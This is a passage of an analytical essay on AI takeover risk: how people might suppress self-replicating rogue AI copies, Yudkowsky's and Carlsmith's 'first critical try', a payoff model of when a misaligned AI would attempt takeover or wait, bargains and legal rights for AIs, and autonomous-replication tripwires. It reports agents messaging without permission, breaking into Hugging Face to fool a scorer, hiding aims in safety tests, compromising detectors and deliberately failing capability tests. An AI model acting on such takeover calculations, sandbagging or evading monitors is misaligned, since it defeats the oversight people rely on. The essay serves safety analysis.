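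The hunters would have one large advantage, because they could run openly in data centres while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for hardware. A rogue population of 2,100 copies, each using eight GPUs, would need 16,800 GPUs. One percent of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 would have been enough to match that. The hunters lose this advantage if the AI near domination already runs the data centres.

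Vermeer considers an unusually powerful AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware. His pessimism applies less to a self-sustaining AI, which would lose its customers in a shutdown and still owe rent. His paper also leaves out local measures, though he notes that if people know where the AI is running, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would do much less damage than using nuclear weapons.

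He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, because several prepared countries might be able to do what one country could not do at short notice. He also strongly emphasizes prevention, since there may be no effective response once such an AI has spread.

### Eradication or suppression

Segerie is right that nobody can eradicate an AI once its weights are online, at least in the sense that nobody can find and delete every copy of a popular open-weight model's files. Even much simpler software, such as Conficker and Mozi, can survive for a long time.

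But a file on a disk can't earn money or attack anyone until somebody runs it. The running population shrinks whenever copies disappear faster than they can pay for replacements, which in the growth formula means that *d* is above (*r* − *c*)/*K*. For the example copy, this means an average life below 125 hours. If defenders reduced it to 100 hours, a population of 2,100 copies would halve about every two weeks and fall to roughly one copy after five months. The defenders wouldn't need a complete list of the copies, but they would have to remove about 21 an hour at the start.

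That is very fast. OpenAI took about seven weeks to stop its own agents after a team first noticed them exchanging messages without permission, even though it owned all the machines. METR thinks small hidden clusters would be impractical to shut down, which also suggests that finding copies this quickly would be difficult. An escaped frontier model could be even harder to suppress, since it might pay for a new copy every 21 hours.

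Combining mechanisms makes the defenders' job easier. Suppose customer checks double the cost of starting a copy to $1,000, and blocked payments reduce a copy's income from $20 an hour to $18. A copy then needs 500 hours to pay for a replacement, so the population shrinks if copies last less than three weeks on average. Each measure is fairly weak by itself, but together they give defenders four times as long to find each copy.

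They would also have to keep going. If they relaxed for a month and the average life rose from 100 hours to 250 at the original prices, the population would grow almost 18-fold, undoing two months of work. One participant in the debate over Segerie's argument put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%.

Removing copies of an AI can also shrink its population without eliminating it, because the remaining copies face less competition for customers or vulnerable machines. Suppose each copy of a worm could make another every 10 hours if unlimited machines were available, but copies last 49 hours and the worm has already captured most of the machines it can reach. Halving the lifetime of its copies would reduce its population by only about a quarter. To eliminate it, defenders would have to remove copies within 10 hours on average, or patch enough machines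 to slow its spread.

Whether suppression is enough depends on what the surviving copies can do. Ten copies that support themselves through fraud would be a matter for the police, even if they were never eliminated, but ten copies of a superintelligence might be able to outmanoeuvre everyone, as the players in the Washington exercise feared. Segerie's argument therefore doesn't establish a point of no return for AIs around human level. People could live with a small population as long as they could keep it small, but they would have to get better at removing copies as the available models improved.

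### Where each mechanism stops working

| Mechanism | What people must still see, own or switch off | One self-sustaining copy | Large scattered population | AI near domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Every copy of the file | Can prevent the escape; useless after a leak or open release | Can keep it from stealing a better model | Little use if the AI works inside the developer |
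| Withdrawing access | The servers that run the model | Stops an agent that depends on a hosted model; no effect on one with its own weights | Same, if the companies can recognise the agents and act together | Works only if the company can manage without the AI |
| Customer checks | Rented chips and the identity of whoever rents them | Make copying more expensive; no effect on hijacked machines | Harder to avoid as it needs more chips | Fail if it controls a trusted customer or the provider |
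| Freezing payments | The AI's payments and the banks or exchanges that handle them | Can remove its profit, though savings delay the effect | Can slow growth without finding any copies | Fails if governments or large companies choose to pay |
| Patching and isolating machines | The machines it might break into | Can keep it out | Can make it shrink if enough owners act | Little use if it already has permission to run |
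| Coordinated takedowns | Most of the network, with legal power to seize it | One hosting company may be enough | Usually temporary unless repeated | Fail if police and governments depend on it |
| Drastic global measures | Networks, power or weapons that the AI doesn't control | Far too costly | May contain it, at enormous cost | Unreliable, and may harm people more than the AI |

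## Judge the mechanisms that depend on a second chance or a bargain

Learning from mistakes, making deals and setting up early warnings are most useful inside the gap, while an AI is strong enough to matter but too weak to dominate the world. If an AI can do very little, people have nothing to bargain over with it and can learn little about stronger systems from its failures. Once an AI can dominate the world, it has no reason to keep a bargain, and people may not survive its failures.

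### Yudkowsky's first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first try with an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but a bad enough mistake on the critical try would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one such try. With unlimited retries, he says, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

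The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, links the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. Before AIs have this advantage, people are safe because a takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards they are safe only if the AIs choose not to try. He describes four forms the advantage could take.

| Who could win | What would have to go wrong | How people might prevent it |
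|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Several AIs acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short period | They all seek power at about the same time | Hard, because cutting off their communication isn't enough |
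| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | They all seek power, perhaps months apart | Notice and correct each case before the next |

A wide gap between surviving alone and dominating the world, for a single escaped copy, helps only with the first row. Carlsmith is most hopeful about that row, and thinks people should aim for a world in which no single AI could ever take over. The other rows also complicate the idea of a warning shot. If one AI openly tries to seize power, others may join in because they hope to share the power it gains, or because they expect tighter controls if it fails.

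Succeeding once isn't enough either, because developers will go on to build more capable AIs. If each generation carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, people would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If developers learned enough to halve the risk each time, the total risk would never exceed 10%.

### How much weak AIs can teach about strong ones

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try, but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky accepts that they will learn something but doubts that it will be enough.

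One of his reasons is that developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill people and correcting it when it succeeds. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also appear only in very capable systems. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately looks better aligned than it is. Half of the problems could appear even later than this one. If ten problems are still to come and developers have a 90% chance of foreseeing and solving each one, they have only about a 35% chance of solving all ten.

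This kind of deception has already appeared. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which models hid their aims during safety tests or resisted attempts to change them. This supports Christiano's view, since researchers found the problem in models too weak to do much harm with it. But by Yudkowsky's reasoning, it also means half of the problems may still be ahead.

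Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building a superintelligence to launching a space probe. NASA's engineers could learn from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but they lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked for eleven months in zero gravity, conditions nobody could reproduce on Earth. Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Neither example shows how closely today's models resemble the first AI that could dominate the world. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, the dispute is about how much of the learning transfers, and historical analogies can't measure that.

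*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, assumes that developers may get alignment wrong. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes that developers make it a top priority to build and test ways of catching and fixing a misaligned model, even after deployment.

Yudkowsky's other space probe, the Viking 1 lander, shows how this can fail. Engineers could correct their mistakes by sending software updates to the lander on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. In Cotra's takeover story, the agents begin by compromising the systems meant to detect them, which would do the same kind of damage on purpose.

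A wide gap gives people time to learn more lessons, though it doesn't make those lessons more relevant. Suppose it takes six months to investigate an incident, find a fix and build it into the next model. People can do this three times if an AI needs 20 months to cross the gap, but not even once if it needs 72 days.

One reader suggested using that time deliberately, by pausing AI development at around human level. Mistakes at that level might produce a new criminal organisation or an unusually clever computer virus, but probably wouldn't kill everyone. The pause would work only if every leading country, including China, agreed to stop, and if people judged correctly which mistakes they could survive.

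### When an AI would act early and when it would wait

People get a warning only if a misaligned AI tries to take power while it can still fail. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) helps predict when an AI would try. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must care about results far enough in the future. An assistant that only wants to deliver a coffee in the next five minutes has no use for a month-long takeover.

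After that, the decision depends on five things. *W* is how much the AI values the world it would have after winning. *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. *F* is the value it puts on trying and failing, and *B* is the value of its best peaceful alternative. If *p* is its chance of success, it should attempt a takeover when

*p* × (*W* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

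In these invented cases, the AI values a successful takeover at 100.

| The AI's situation | *I* | *F* | *B* | It tries if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a modest peaceful alternative | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| It also dislikes lying and killing | 20 | 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| It has no such dislikes but dreads failure | 0 | −20 | 10 | 25% |
| It expects people to retrain it soon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

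An AI that expects retraining has little to lose, so even a 1% chance of success is enough reason for it to try to take over. The attempt would almost certainly fail, and it would warn people of the danger. An AI that dreads failure would wait until it was much stronger before trying.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover assume that *p* is close to 100% and that the AI has many ways to win. In that case, its fear of failure hardly matters, and it can probably find a way to win without doing anything it dislikes. With a lower *p* and fewer options, the AI's other motives matter much more. Even imperfect training against lying might then be enough to stop it.

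The AI also has to choose when to act. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning if it acts today and a 40% chance if it acts in a year. Each month it waits, there is a 5% chance that its developer retrains it or a rival AI takes over first. It has a 54% chance of getting through the year, so waiting gives it a 22% chance of winning, and it should wait. If the monthly risk is 15%, waiting gives it less than a 6% chance, so it should act now, provided that a 10% chance of winning is better than its peaceful alternative.

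If the gap is wider and the AI needs four years to reach a 40% chance, waiting gives it only about a 3% chance, even at the lower monthly risk. A wide gap therefore makes warning shots more likely and easier to survive. Frequent retraining does too, though it also gives the AI a reason to rebel.

These calculations depend on the assumption that an AI makes them. A model could act on impulse or misjudge its chances. The incidents of 2026 look more like impulse or misjudgment than a carefully timed rebellion.

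### What people did with the warnings of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer within days, so they had no reason to wait until they were stronger. Two months earlier, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay had argued that people can survive misaligned AIs that merely cheat, whereas AIs that plan to seize power may leave no second chance. People learned from the incident that instances of a model that cheats will readily join each other's attacks, and that monitors must be turned on to help.

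But nobody learned what a model with long-term ambitions would do if it could win. Developers can't safely test this by giving the model a real chance to win. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because the model has to turn down the dangerous option the first time that option is available.

OpenAI locked away the model behind the attack and delayed some of its other training. About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI research might soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Clark presents the statement as a reaction to the year's warning shots. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and senior scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

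The statement calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because those tools don't exist yet. It doesn't call for a slowdown, and it says that intense competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The White House reached an accord with AI companies that year, but it is voluntary, so a company that fears falling behind can ignore it.

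This is a mixed result for second chances. The people building the most capable models took the warning seriously enough to ask publicly for a way to slow down, and one company paused some of its work to its own disadvantage, but neither step would bind a competitor. One respondent to Yudkowsky's essay doubted that even a failed AI takeover would lead to lasting protection against the next attempt, and the response to a much smaller incident gives little reason to disagree.

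### Why threats and promises fail

People could also try to give a misaligned AI reasons not to attack. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property, gives it reasons to attack. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can pursue its own goals only if it resists, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down.

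They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace. In this simplified version, the first number is people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people don't attack, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

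Deterrence means threatening to punish an attack, and it works only if the AI has something to lose. In Carlsmith's terms, the threat makes failure (*F*) worse for the AI than obedience (*B*). Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI already expects people to switch it off, so threatening to switch it off for misbehaving adds very little. If obedience and failure both end in deletion, *B* equals *F*, and any chance of winning is worth taking.

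Promising not to shut the AI down would give it something to lose, but Salib and Goldstein see two problems with this. As AIs become more capable, people will be tempted to break the promise, and they can't prove in advance that they won't. The promise also helps the AI only by making people worse off. Depending on how much each side expects to gain from attacking, there may be no version of the promise that makes peace the better choice for both.

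### Trade and legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They want courts to enforce billions of small deals between people and AIs. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up. They don't expect a court to enforce a grand treaty between people and AIs, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue.

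Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, each year of trade is worth 1 to both sides and an attack ends the trade. Ten years of peace are worth 13 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is still worth 5. Neither side gains by attacking if it trusts the other to keep the peace, but it still does better by fighting if it expects an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why economically connected countries go to war less often, though the European powers traded heavily with each other before 1914.

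The AI must also continue to have a reason to buy what people sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is better at everything still gains by leaving some jobs to others. Suppose that in one hour an AI can do either $1,000 worth of research or bookkeeping that would take a person two hours. The AI would gain by paying a person less than $1,000 to do that bookkeeping and spending the hour on research.

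That works while AI labour is scarce. The example copy in earlier sections costs $16 an hour and runs 100 instances, so an extra instance costs 16 cents an hour. If anyone can start one, a person who takes two hours to do the bookkeeping an instance does in one can't charge more than 8 cents an hour. If Patel is right that computing will become much more expensive, people's work will stay valuable for longer. People also own land, power stations and chips that an AI might rent, but a strong enough AI could take them.

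Legal rights would also weaken some mechanisms for stopping an AI. A self-sustaining AI with a legal bank account could rent chips openly and pass customer checks. It would find more customers and lose fewer copies, so rights would make the lower threshold easier to cross. In return, people would know where the AI was, and courts could fine it or seize its property. Salib and Goldstein argue that imposing legal duties on AIs won't be useful until people give them these rights. They also say that rights won't remove the danger, and their argument best suits AIs that are still too weak to win.

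### A secure share or a small chance of everything

Suppose an AI can either accept a guaranteed share *s* of the world's resources or attempt a takeover that gives it everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept the share whenever *s* is larger than *p*. An AI with a 0.1% chance of winning would accept a 1% share, but it would reject the same offer once its chance rose to 5%.

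Some AIs might be easier to satisfy. If an AI values its first resources much more than later ones, a small share gives it much of what it wants. The last column is for an AI that values a share at its square root, so 1% of the resources is worth 10% as much to it as all of them.

| Chance of winning | Share needed if value is proportional | Share needed if the first resources matter most |
|---|---|---|
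| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Either way, people would have to give up most of the world to satisfy an AI that was nearly certain to win. Even 1% of the world economy is about $1 trillion a year. If 50 AIs with different aims each had a 1% chance of winning alone, people would have to give up half the world economy to satisfy them all.

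Katja Grace thinks many AIs would choose a small share without any formal deal (*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, world spirit sock stack). An AI with unusual values could promote them openly, by writing about them or mentioning them to the billions of people it talks to. She guesses that this is the better strategy for AIs that are more powerful than an ordinary person but not powerful enough to take over. These AIs would be more visible than ones that hide their aims and wait, but they might change what people value long before any AI could take over, and people might not like the result.

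An attacker also loses something by using violence, as Matthew Barnett argued in reply to Carlsmith. If a takeover would destroy a third of what the AI wanted, a 30% chance of winning is worth only as much as a guaranteed 20% share. This is a good point about AIs that would have to fight a long war, but an AI that could win quickly would destroy much less.

The bargain's biggest weakness is that *p*, the AI's chance of winning, changes after the two sides agree. If it starts at 1% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% in three years. The AI could accept 2% of the world's resources, spend them on computing power and attack later. People would then have funded its progress towards being able to dominate the world. They could instead pay in something less useful for a takeover. They could also promise to pay once they have safer and more powerful AI to protect them, but the AI would have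 to trust that promise.

Developers could offer that kind of delayed payment to an AI that admits it is misaligned or helps them align its successors. Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of taking over, and they promise it 5% of the world's resources later. If it thinks they are 60% likely to succeed and keep their word, the offer is worth 3% and it should accept, but at 30% the offer is worth only 1.5% and it should refuse. Developers who want to make such deals should therefore start keeping small promises to AIs now, while they could still break them with little consequence.

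A reader of Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubted that an AI capable enough to be really useful would accept such a bargain. The developers would also have to check that its help was genuine, and the reader didn't think anyone had a promising way to do this at scale. That objection is strongest when the AI designs its own successors, because a hidden flaw in them could give it everything it had agreed to give up. Developers could more easily check a simpler service, such as pointing out a security hole or revealing another AI's plot.

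### Autonomous replication as a tripwire

A tripwire is a test result that people agree in advance to act on. Ngo has said that researchers introduced autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) mainly as a benchmark, because it is easier to measure than other dangers and tends to increase along with them. He also said Christiano regretted that so many people had come to treat it as a threat in itself. On this view, a model passing an ARA test should concern its developer even if rogue copies would never be much of a threat.

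Greenblatt makes a related argument that ruling out ARA roughly limits how dangerous a model can be. A model that can't rent a server or keep itself running probably can't defeat everyone by itself. This supports using the test to clear weak models, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model is once it can do these things.

How much warning the test gives depends on the gap. Suppose a developer tests its models every two months and needs four months to act on a bad result. In the worst case, a model becomes capable of ARA just after a test, and six months pass before the developer has acted.

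| | Small gap | Large gap | Skipped threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from ARA to being able to dominate | 3 months | 24 months | The AI can dominate without being capable of ARA |
| Delay before people act | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | People may never act |
| Time left | None; up to 3 months too late | At least 18 months | None |

If the gap is small, the developer could move the tripwire earlier and stop when a model can do, say, half of what ARA requires, but it would then have to stop more often for harmless models. If the gap is large, ARA is a good tripwire, and the developer could add a second one further along, such as the ability to keep a hidden deployment running inside a company.

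Neither change helps with an AI that skips the lower threshold. The developer would have to test how much damage that AI could do with the access it already has. But a model that wanted to avoid a shutdown could fail the test on purpose, so a low score is evidence of limited danger only if the developer is confident that the model was trying.

The ARA tripwire may be crossed soon anyway, since Anthropic's researchers expect small models to be able to spread unaided by the end of 2026. If developers haven't decided by then how to respond, the test result will come too late for them to do so.

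### If there is no gap

If the first AI that can sustain itself can also dominate the world, people will have no warning shot to learn from and no weak AI to bargain with. They then have to either align the AI before anyone, including the developer's own staff, runs it with real access, or not build it.

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful and useful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doesn't think developers are on course to achieve even that. One reader of his later essay put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could see a model forming a dangerous plan, they could stop it before it acted, and an otherwise fatal mistake would become recoverable. But they would have to trust the method before they had ever tried it on an AI that could take over the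 world.

Not building the AI avoids the critical try for as long as everyone complies. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A careful developer can't solve this by building a weaker AI, because someone else will build the stronger one. Even if all the large developers agreed to stop, he thinks they would only gain time unless chips and software both stopped improving everywhere.

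Another reader replied that a ban is a one-shot problem too, since a single secret project could defeat it. That is a reason to prepare the ban carefully, but a failed ban wouldn't necessarily be fatal. Inspectors might find a secret project before it finished, and they could then improve their methods, whereas nobody could improve anything after losing to the AI. The tools for slowing down that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for would be essential, and governments would need them working before anyone started training the dangerous model.
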